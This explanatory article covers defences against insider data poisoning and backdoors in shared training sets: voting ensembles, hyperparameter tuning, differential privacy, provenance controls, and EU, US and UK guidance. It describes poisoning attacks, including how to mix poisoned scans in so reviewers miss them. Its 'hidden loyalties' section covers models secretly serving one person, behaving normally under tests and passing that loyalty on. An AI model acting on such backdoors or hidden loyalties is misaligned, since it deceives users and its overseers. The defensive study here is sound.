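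The researchers tested SafeNet against the same attacks that had succeeded on pooled training. On the handwritten 1s and 7s, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0% and stayed at 0% with up to 9 of the 20 contributors poisoned. With one poisoned contributor, the targeted attack still succeeded on 21% of low-confidence images, down from 94%, and on 32% in the test with clothing photographs and ten contributors.

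These images are ambiguous, so the unpoisoned models already disagree about them and a single vote can decide the result. Some of the 21% would have been wrong even without an attack. The equivalent in a hospital would be a faint or unusual case of pneumonia, where a doctor might most want a second opinion from the model.

Chaudhari and colleagues also worked out how many poisoned contributors the whole system can tolerate. If each honest model is wrong with probability p, and t of the m contributors always vote for the wrong answer, the expected number of wrong votes is t + p(m − t). This stays below half of m as long as

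t < m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p)).

For 20 hospitals whose models are wrong 20% of the time, the limit is seven attackers. If the models are wrong 40% of the time, it falls to three. The calculation assumes that honest models make mistakes independently, which is optimistic because the same faint cases are difficult for all the hospitals' models.

### What voting costs

For CIFAR-10, ten contributors each retrained the last layer of a network that already recognised everyday objects. On average, a contributor's own model was right 54.0% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the vote and about 65% for a model trained on everyone's data, so the vote kept roughly four fifths of the benefit of pooling. On the clothing photographs, the vote did as well as pooled training.

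The guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 is much lower. No single contributor could have changed the correct answer for 51.9% of test images, and no two could have changed it for 39.8%. The first figure is below the average accuracy of a contributor working alone, but this comparison understates the defence's value. The figure is calculated for an attacker who can choose a different contributor to corrupt for every image, while a real attacker would control the same hospital throughout.

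Rare diseases are a more serious problem. If only three of the 20 hospitals have enough cases of a disease to learn to recognize it, the other 17 will outvote them whenever it appears. These errors would barely lower average accuracy, so they would be easy to miss.

The vote also works less well when contributors' data differ strongly. Chaudhari and colleagues tested this by giving each contributor a different mix of clothing types. SafeNet still worked with moderate differences, but in the most extreme case the average model scored 17% on the shared test set, compared with about 10% for guessing, and the protection failed. They advise against using SafeNet in such cases. The shared test reveals the problem before anyone uses the model.

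SafeNet makes predictions more slowly than a single model because it has to run many models. In the test on clothing photographs, an encrypted prediction took 26 milliseconds with SafeNet and 3.5 with a single model, although training was up to 39 times faster because contributors did most of it themselves. If all the contributors start from the same public network and retrain only its last layer, the servers can run the shared layers once, and a prediction takes only 1.6 times as long as with a single model. But a backdoor in the shared network would then affect every contributor's model, and the guarantee doesn't cover that.

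### Training settings that resist backdoors

Some projects can't replace their single model with 20. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov designed *Mithridates* for engineers who want to keep their existing training system and change only its settings. Engineers already try many combinations of settings to find the most accurate one. Mithridates adds resistance to backdoors as a second goal:

1. Find settings that give good accuracy.
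2. Plant a very easy backdoor in copies of the training data at increasing poison fractions, and find the resistance point, where the backdoor reaches about half of its maximum success.
3. Poison the data at twice that fraction, and search for settings that keep accuracy high and the backdoor's success low.
4. Measure the resistance point again with the new settings.

The test backdoor is a patch that covers 5% of the image. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that a real attacker has no use for a larger trigger, since a patch that large can fool an unpoisoned model. Smaller or subtler triggers are harder to learn, so a real backdoor should need at least as much poison as the test backdoor.

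The new settings raised this limit by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3 on five datasets, at a cost of 1.3 to 3.3 points of accuracy. The researchers also tried realistic backdoors on CIFAR-10, which they had strengthened to need less poison:

| Backdoor | Resistance point before | Resistance point after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large test patch | 0.006% | 0.032% | 2.8 points |
| Faint pattern with correct labels | 0.018% | 0.066% | 3.5 points |
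| Trigger that gives different labels to different images | 0.053% | 0.143% | 3.3 points |
| Single pixel | 0.194% | 0.588% | 2.5 points |
| Pattern that moves and changes size | 0.256% | 0.776% | 3.1 points |

The hospital attacker's poison fraction is 0.1%. If these figures applied to X-rays, the new settings would change the outcome for only one of the five backdoors, the one with different labels. The first two would still work, and the last two would have mostly failed without the new settings. The figures probably don't transfer exactly. If the number of poisoned samples matters more than their fraction, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, a percentage measured on 50,000 images understates the risk to the hospitals' pool, which is twice that size.

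Much higher resistance greatly reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell 15 points when the limit for the test patch was raised about ninefold, and 42 points when it was raised about a hundredfold. The resistant settings also did more harm to rare classes, lowering accuracy on cats when the researchers removed 90% of the cat pictures from the training set. A model that is slow to learn a backdoor from a few unusual samples will also be slow to learn a rare disease from them.

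The search took about 500 training runs of eight to ten minutes each for CIFAR-10, or around three days on one graphics card. A project whose model takes a week to train might not be able to run the full search, but it could still measure its resistance point, perhaps with fewer runs.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a limit on how much the result of a calculation can depend on any one person's data. Its purpose is to protect privacy, but the same limit applies to a poisoner. Take two pools that differ only in one contributor's data. A training method has differential privacy at the level of contributors if, for every possible set of resulting models,

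probability with one pool ≤ e^ε × probability with the other.

The number ε sets the strength of the limit. At ε = 1, a contributor can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, so a backdoor that would arise by chance once in a million runs would arise at most 2.7 times in a million. At ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000.

Many systems apply the limit to single samples instead. If an attacker contributes 100 samples, the factor e^ε is then raised to the 100th power. At ε = 1 this gives e^100, which is too large a bound to rule out anything. A consortium that wants protection from a dishonest hospital therefore has to ask whether the promised ε covers a single sample or a hospital's entire contribution.

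The usual method, DP-SGD, caps the size of each sample's gradient and adds random noise to the total. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that capping every gradient separately slows training and requires special software, and that the method is known to harm under-represented groups. *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the loss of usefulness may be significant for large models. Protecting a whole hospital takes more noise than protecting one scan, and 20 hospitals provide few honest contributions to average the noise out.

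Chaudhari and colleagues add noise to SafeNet's votes rather than to its training. One contributor can move one vote from one label to another, which changes the counts by a total of two. Adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 2/ε to each count is enough to hide that change. At ε = 1, a vote of 15 to 5 would come out wrong about 1% of the time, and a vote of 12 to 8 about 14% of the time. The noise makes the guarantee against poisoning probabilistic and adds little protection beyond what the vote already gives. Its main use is to stop users of the model from learning about a hospital's data. Each answer weakens that privacy, so ε has to be smaller if the model will answer many questions.

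### Whether this works for large language models

A consortium probably couldn't afford to pretrain 20 large language models for a vote, but it could cheaply fine-tune 20 versions of an existing model with LoRA. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) uses this approach to extend voting to models that write text.

Text is harder to protect than a label because there are many good ways to say the same thing. Suppose 20 models vote on the next word of an answer. Nine vote for "You", eight for "To", three for "First" and none for "Bleach", which would begin a dangerous instruction. One poisoned model could change the winner from "You" to "To", but that does no harm. To make "Bleach" win outright, the attacker would have to corrupt seven models, leaving "You" and "To" with five votes each. Ghitu and Wicker call protection against any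 change *stability* and protection against a particular harmful output *validity*. Their algorithm calculates how many models an attacker must corrupt to force the harmful output.

In their largest test, the models had to choose the right software tool for a request. The researchers randomly divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of an open 1-billion-parameter model on each part. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the models' vote to a particular wrong tool. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. A certified answer can still be wrong, because the guarantee only means that poison didn't change it.

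Training all 500 versions took less than two hours on one graphics card, but a single answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. The models choose each word jointly, and none can continue until that word is chosen. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay for anyone who could afford the hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but it reduced the median guarantee to 163 examples and accuracy to 54%.

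Ghitu and Wicker also split a set of human ratings into 20 parts and trained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on them. If an attacker could poison one rating, the basic method guaranteed that only the first six tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer would stay the same. With nine poisoned ratings, it guaranteed less than one token on average. Guarantees of validity covered more of the answer, at more than 20 tokens with one poisoned rating and eight or nine tokens with nine. Ghitu and Wicker split the ratings at random, but the same counting would apply if each model were trained on one contributor's ratings, and the guarantees for nine poisoned ratings would then cover nine dishonest contributors. The models would probably agree less often, because contributors' ratings differ more than random samples do.

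The vote stopped most of a real attack that used far more poison than these guarantees cover. The researchers poisoned 10% of the ratings with the PoisonBench attack, which makes a model mention a chosen company or topic. In the case where the attack worked best, its success rate fell from 48.9% with one model to 5.7% with the vote. If the poison was spread evenly, all 20 models learned from it, so the vote can't have worked by confining it to a few. Perhaps the models favored mentioning the company or topic at different points in the answer, so each mention was usually outvoted. An attacker who knew about the vote might be able to make the models favor the same point.

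*FlexOlmo* (2025), a language model from the Allen Institute for AI and others, keeps contributors separate with less computation. Each data owner trains its own *expert*, a section of the network, and the project joins the experts without training them together. Users can later switch off an owner's expert without retraining the model, so a project that traced poisoning to one contributor could remove that contributor's influence almost at once. But a routing system chooses which experts to use for each input instead of having them all vote, and it might send a prompt with a trigger straight to the poisoned one.

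Tuning the training settings is easier to apply to fine-tuning than to pretraining, where hundreds of trial runs would be too expensive. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov ran one small language test, in which BERT, a 109-million-parameter model, judged whether one sentence follows from another. New settings raised the resistance point from about 10 poisoned examples to 39 out of 2,490, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Souly and colleagues saw a similar effect in a much larger model when they lowered the learning rate. Neither change would stop a contributor who can supply a few hundred examples.

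## Organisational controls and official guidance

A few hundred bad examples can do harm only if they reach the shared training set, so a project can also control who adds, changes and checks data. Most of these controls predate machine learning and were developed to prevent fraud and sabotage by an organisation's own staff. They work best against people who do something their job doesn't allow. A contributor that poisons the data it supplies is harder to stop, because it is allowed to supply data.

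### Who may change the data

*Least privilege* means that each account has only the access its owner needs. In the X-ray project, a hospital could upload scans to its own folder but couldn't change anyone else's. An annotator could label only assigned scans, and the pipeline engineer could read the finished pool but not write to it. This stops an engineer from altering scans after the curator has checked them. It could also have prevented the alleged tampering with a colleague's files described by former ByteDance employees. A thief who takes over an account gets only that account's permissions. But a hospital still has to be able to upload its own 5,000 scans, and that is more than enough for a backdoor. The administrator who sets the permissions can also usually grant themselves more.

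*Separation of duties* means that no single person controls every step of a sensitive task. A curator who merges the shares, runs the screening and chooses the test set could add 100 scans and exempt them from screening. If different people do these jobs, the curator would have to recruit or fool a colleague. The rule doesn't stop a malicious contributor, who can poison the data without holding any of these jobs. Small projects also struggle to follow it because one engineer may be the only person who understands the pipeline.

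A project can also require a second person to approve any change to the dataset before it takes effect, as software teams do for changes to code. This works well against unexpected changes, because the approver will want to know why an engineer is asking to replace 100 scans a week after the pool has closed. It works less well for routine contributions. The approver expects 5,000 new scans from each hospital and can't examine them as closely as ten lines of code, so they may check only the number of files and the name of the sender.

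### Vetting, monitoring and departures

Before giving someone access, an employer can check their identity, qualifications, criminal record and conflicts of interest. These checks may keep out someone who applies for a job to sabotage the project. They can't reveal who will develop a grudge later, and they don't help when an attacker hijacks an honest employee's account. In a consortium, each hospital vets its own staff, so the project depends on the checks made by the least careful member and by any labelling firm the members hire.

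The best-known evidence on insiders comes from *Insider Threat Study* (2005), for which the US Secret Service and CERT, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders in critical industries. About 30% of the saboteurs had an arrest record, so a criminal-record check would have found nothing on most of them. In most cases the trigger was an event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute, which no check at hiring could have revealed.

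Monitoring can catch some of what vetting misses. The project logs who opens or changes data and looks for unusual activity, such as a login from a new country or a large upload in the middle of the night. Monitoring works best against hijacked accounts, because a thief rarely knows the owner's habits. It can also expose an engineer who edits files outside their normal work. It won't flag a malicious contributor who sends the usual number of scans on the usual day.

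Removing access when someone leaves is a simpler control, and the evidence for it is stronger. In the CERT study, 59% of the saboteurs were former employees or contractors, and fewer than half of all saboteurs had authorised access when they attacked. Closing accounts promptly would probably have prevented some of these attacks. With a shared pool, however, the departing employee works for the hospital, so the project won't know they have left unless the hospital reports it. Logins that expire every few months reduce this problem. Expiry doesn't undo anything the person submitted before leaving, so the project might want to recheck that person's last few batches.

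The CERT study can't show how well any of these controls work. It includes only attacks that happened and were noticed, and it has no comparison group of organisations that used a particular control. The cases are also more than 20 years old. A saboteur who deletes files or shuts down a network leaves obvious damage, while an insider who poisons training data may have different motives and a better chance of staying hidden.

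### Records of who supplied and changed each sample

Access rules are easier to enforce if the project records *provenance*, meaning who supplied each piece of data and how it changed afterwards. A *versioned dataset* keeps every earlier state of the pool, so a curator can compare two versions or restore an earlier one. A *lineage log* records the scripts and settings that turned the original scans into training samples. If a model goes wrong, investigators can use both to check when a suspicious scan arrived and whether its label has changed.

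A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one pixel of a scan gives a completely different hash, and with a modern hash function it is practically impossible to make a different scan with the same one. The curator can therefore record the hash of an approved file and later check that nobody has altered it. Of course, an insider who can change both the scan and the recorded hash can defeat this check. A *ledger* makes that harder by including the previous hash in each new one:

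hᵢ = H(record i, hᵢ₋₁),

where H is the hash function. If someone changes record 40, its hash no longer matches and neither does any later one. The insider could recalculate them all, but a hospital that has kept a copy of the latest hash would still see the difference.

A contributor creates a *digital signature* by signing the hash of a batch with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without a hospital's secret key, an engineer who invents 100 scans can't make them look as though they came from that hospital.

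The US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends all of these records in *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to sign the original data and to have anyone who revises it sign the revision. They also recommend a signed, append-only ledger, which lets people add entries but not change or remove them. If someone crops a scan, the project should store the result as a new entry and document the change. The agencies hope the ledger will prevent any one party from altering data without leaving evidence.

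Hashes also help when a contributor adds images from the web. Many public image collections are only lists of links, and anyone who buys an expired web domain can replace the images behind its links. The agencies estimate that an attacker can spend as little as $60 to gain enough control of some collections to poison them. If the list includes a hash of each original image, the contributor can discard any image that no longer matches.

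A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved a batch and that nobody has changed it since, but it is no evidence that the batch is free of poisoned data. If a hospital signs a batch of 5,000 scans that includes 100 mislabelled ones, the signature protects them all from alteration, including the mislabelled ones. The agencies make a related point about content credentials, which are signed records attached to images and other media. These give information about a file's origin but can't establish whether its content is true.

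The agencies also suggest requiring suppliers to certify that their data is free from "known compromised data". A careful supplier may search harder before signing, and a false certificate could help in a later lawsuit against the supplier. But a hospital could sign without knowing that an employee had poisoned the data, or it could lie.

ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* recommends encryption as a further safeguard. Encryption prevents outsiders from reading the scans, and some forms also reveal tampering during transfer. It does not stop an authorised contributor from submitting poisoned data, because the project will encrypt that data along with the rest.

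### One poisoned batch on its way to training

Suppose someone tries to add 100 pneumonia scans to the pool, each with a white square in the corner and the label "healthy". The project requires a physical security key to log in and a separate signing key for each hospital. It screens new data, has a second person open some of the scans, and records a hash of the approved pool. The table shows what happens to the batch for three different attackers.

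| Check | Thief with a hospital's password | Engineer who swaps scans after approval | Hospital's own data manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Fails without the physical key | Passes | Passes |
| Signature on the batch | Fails without the signing key | Avoids it | Passes |
| Screening for suspicious scans | Might fail | Avoids it | Might fail |
| Second person opens some scans | Might fail | Avoids it | Might fail |
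| Hash check before training | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The engineer makes the swap after the first four checks, but the pool no longer matches its approved hash. The NSA and its partners advise aborting training and auditing the whole database when the hashes don't match. The hash check doesn't protect the project if the same engineer runs it, which is a good reason to have someone else run it.

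The data manager passes every check on identity or alteration. Only the screening and the second person's review cover the scans themselves. The manager will probably mix the 100 poisoned scans with the hospital's other 4,900, because if they arrived together, with a square on each, a reviewer who opened five of them would probably notice. A reviewer who opens a random 5% of the mixed submission is almost certain to see at least one poisoned scan, but still has to recognise that something is wrong with it. If they recognise half of the poisoned scans they open, they have about a 92% chance of noticing at least one. For clean-label poison with a faint mark, they might recognise only one in 50, which lowers the chance to about 10%.

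The project also needs to decide in advance what to do if the reviewer finds something. ITPro recommends a written procedure for isolating affected datasets. The project could hold back all 5,000 scans from the hospital until someone explains the squares. That would protect the model without accusing anybody, since a faulty scanner or export script could have produced the squares.

### Guidance that advises

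A hospital consortium doesn't have to follow any of the American and British guidance described here. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA "encouraged" federal bodies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the joint guidance. NIST also describes the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues as voluntary. The taxonomy is mainly useful for naming attacks and comparing possible defences, not as a checklist. In August 2025, NIST proposed something closer to a checklist when it began to adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI systems.

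The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and mentions data poisoning as one of the risks that set AI apart from other software. The government intended it as the basis for an international standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. Voluntary advice like this can become binding if a customer or consortium writes it into a contract.

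The joint guidance from the NSA and its partners covers shared data in more detail than the other documents. The agencies tell organisations to protect data against insiders from the moment it arrives. They also recommend screening the data before every training run and combining several models, so that the others can outvote one that has been poisoned.

The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples, provided there are few of them. This can help against ordinary false labels, but it does much less against a backdoor because the added data doesn't contain the trigger.

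The agencies also suggest that a sudden change in a model's performance points to an attack, while a gradual one is more likely to come from *data drift*, in which the inputs become different from the training data over time. That is reasonable for an attack on general accuracy, but a model with a backdoor may show no change in performance until somebody uses the trigger.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union addresses data poisoning in law through its AI Act. Article 15, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many medical uses. Providers must give these systems an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data.

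The duty doesn't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date is meant for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, so it probably covers a diagnostic model sold as a medical device.

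Article 15 is unclear about how much protection against insiders it requires. It requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they work, but a hospital permitted to supply data is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party. The sentence on data poisoning has no such restriction, so a court could well apply it to a dishonest contributor. However, that sentence covers "technical solutions", whereas the paragraph on errors and faults requires "technical and organisational measures". A provider might therefore argue that the poisoning rule requires data screening but not background checks or a second person's approval.

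Article 15 also sets no numerical standard, such as the number of poisoned samples a model must withstand. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models.

### The EU code for the most advanced models

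The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply. The code's security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. These companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the code, but those that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance in another way.

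The security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has an unusually broad definition of insider threats. It covers senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have joined the company, as well as AI models that act against their developer from within. Signatories agree to the following measures against them:

- background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably get, access to the unreleased model's parameters
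- training for staff on how to recognise and report insider threats
- isolation of models from other systems, so that a model can't copy itself elsewhere
- checks of the training data for signs of tampering
- periodic tests of staff integrity.

Only the fourth item deals directly with poisoned data, and the code leaves the developer to decide how to carry it out. The background checks cover people who could steal or change the model's parameters. They do not cover an annotator or data supplier without that access, who could still supply enough fine-tuning examples to plant a simple backdoor.

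A signatory can also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, as long as it explains why. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little from a weaker model, but poisoning such a model could still harm its users.

Other parts of the code may help indirectly. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved, which could bring more cases to light. They also commit to promoting a healthy attitude to risk among staff. The code gives several examples of this, including not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about serious risks. A colleague may notice a suspicious change long before any software does, but this helps only if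 they feel safe enough to report it.

### What AI developers have promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI appear on the European Commission's list of signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Signing commits a company to the code's measures but doesn't show how well it has carried them out. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches the code's measures to industry practices. Such a comparison can show that a measure is realistic, but an outsider would need access to a company to find out whether its staff follow the measure.

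The code gives *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, as an example of guidance that developers can use. RAND was concerned with the theft of a model's weights, another name for its parameters. It defined five security levels according to the attacker that a company should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
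| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

Insiders first appear at level 3, which suggests that a company can have decent protection against outside hackers and still be vulnerable to its own staff. The levels are less useful for judging protection against poisoning. Limiting the number of people who can read the weights helps prevent theft, but a poisoner only has to get data into the training set and may never see the weights. A company could therefore reach level 3 for theft while accepting fine-tuning examples from contractors it barely knows.

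Developers' public statements about security often emphasise protecting model weights. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it announced more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. The same rule could apply to training data, but it would be harder to follow because many people add or change data every day, while few need to copy a model's weights.

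### Hidden loyalties

The most serious proposed use of insider access is to make a model secretly serve one person. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that somebody inside an AI company could give its models a *secret loyalty*. The models would appear to work for their users and the company but would advance that person's interests when they had an opportunity.

They argue that someone who wants to seize power has always needed help from soldiers, officials and others who might refuse. If AI systems take over much of this work, a person who controls the systems needs fewer human supporters. The danger grows if governments and armed forces all use models from the same company, since one act of tampering could then affect many institutions. A model with a hidden loyalty might also help train its successor and pass the loyalty on, even after the person responsible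 had lost access.

Training a loyal model would be much harder than planting the backdoors in current experiments. The model would have to recognise opportunities in unfamiliar situations, act on them sensibly and behave normally during tests. In what is probably the closest experiment, Draganov and colleagues gave models a general preference, but the attack depended on poisoning a large share of the data. A senior employee who controls the whole fine-tuning set therefore has a much better chance than one contributor among 20.

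Many people work on a leading model and some of them could notice an attack, but Davidson and colleagues argue that this protection weakens as AI systems do more of the development work. Their argument is mainly a forecast about more capable systems with more responsibility, and there is little direct evidence on how likely such an attack is. But it also identifies a weakness in the usual controls, because a junior engineer may not feel able to reject a change that the head of the company wants.

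The controls against a senior insider therefore have to come from people who don't depend on that insider. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits that look specifically for hidden loyalties, and security strong enough to stop even senior staff from tampering with a model. The EU code includes a version of separation of duties for executives. A company can meet the code's rules on responsibility by assigning risk monitoring to a senior manager who isn't also in charge of research or products. This gives the monitor some independence, although both executives may still report to the same chief executive.

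### What the controls cost

Reviewing data takes time, especially when only experts can do it. If radiologists spend one minute on each scan, checking 5% of the hospitals' pool takes about 83 hours, and checking all of it takes nearly 1,700. Approval rules also delay honest corrections, since a hospital that finds a labelling error may have to wait for a second person to approve the correction. Engineers under pressure may start approving each other's changes without checking them.

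Hashes, signatures and expiring logins need much less staff time once the system is running. Most of the work is in setting them up and managing the keys. A hospital that loses its signing key can't submit data until the project issues a new one. If the process for replacing keys is too easy, an attacker can also use it to gain access.

Detailed records can conflict with privacy. An append-only ledger is supposed to keep everything, but a patient may have the right to have a scan deleted, and the NSA and its partners accept that projects may need to delete old material. A project can reduce the conflict by keeping only hashes in the ledger and storing the scans elsewhere. It can then delete a scan and still show that the rest of the record is intact. But investigators can't examine the deleted scan if they later need to trace a mistake to it.

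Monitoring and vetting also affect staff privacy and can damage trust. Integrity tests that tempt employees to break a rule may be the worst. In the CERT study, sabotage usually followed a conflict at work, so a project that treats its contributors as suspects could create some of the resentment it is trying to guard against. Contributors will probably accept rules more easily if they apply equally to everyone, including the project's leaders. It may also help to explain that a signed record protects honest contributors, since a hospital can use it to prove that somebody else altered its scans after it submitted them.
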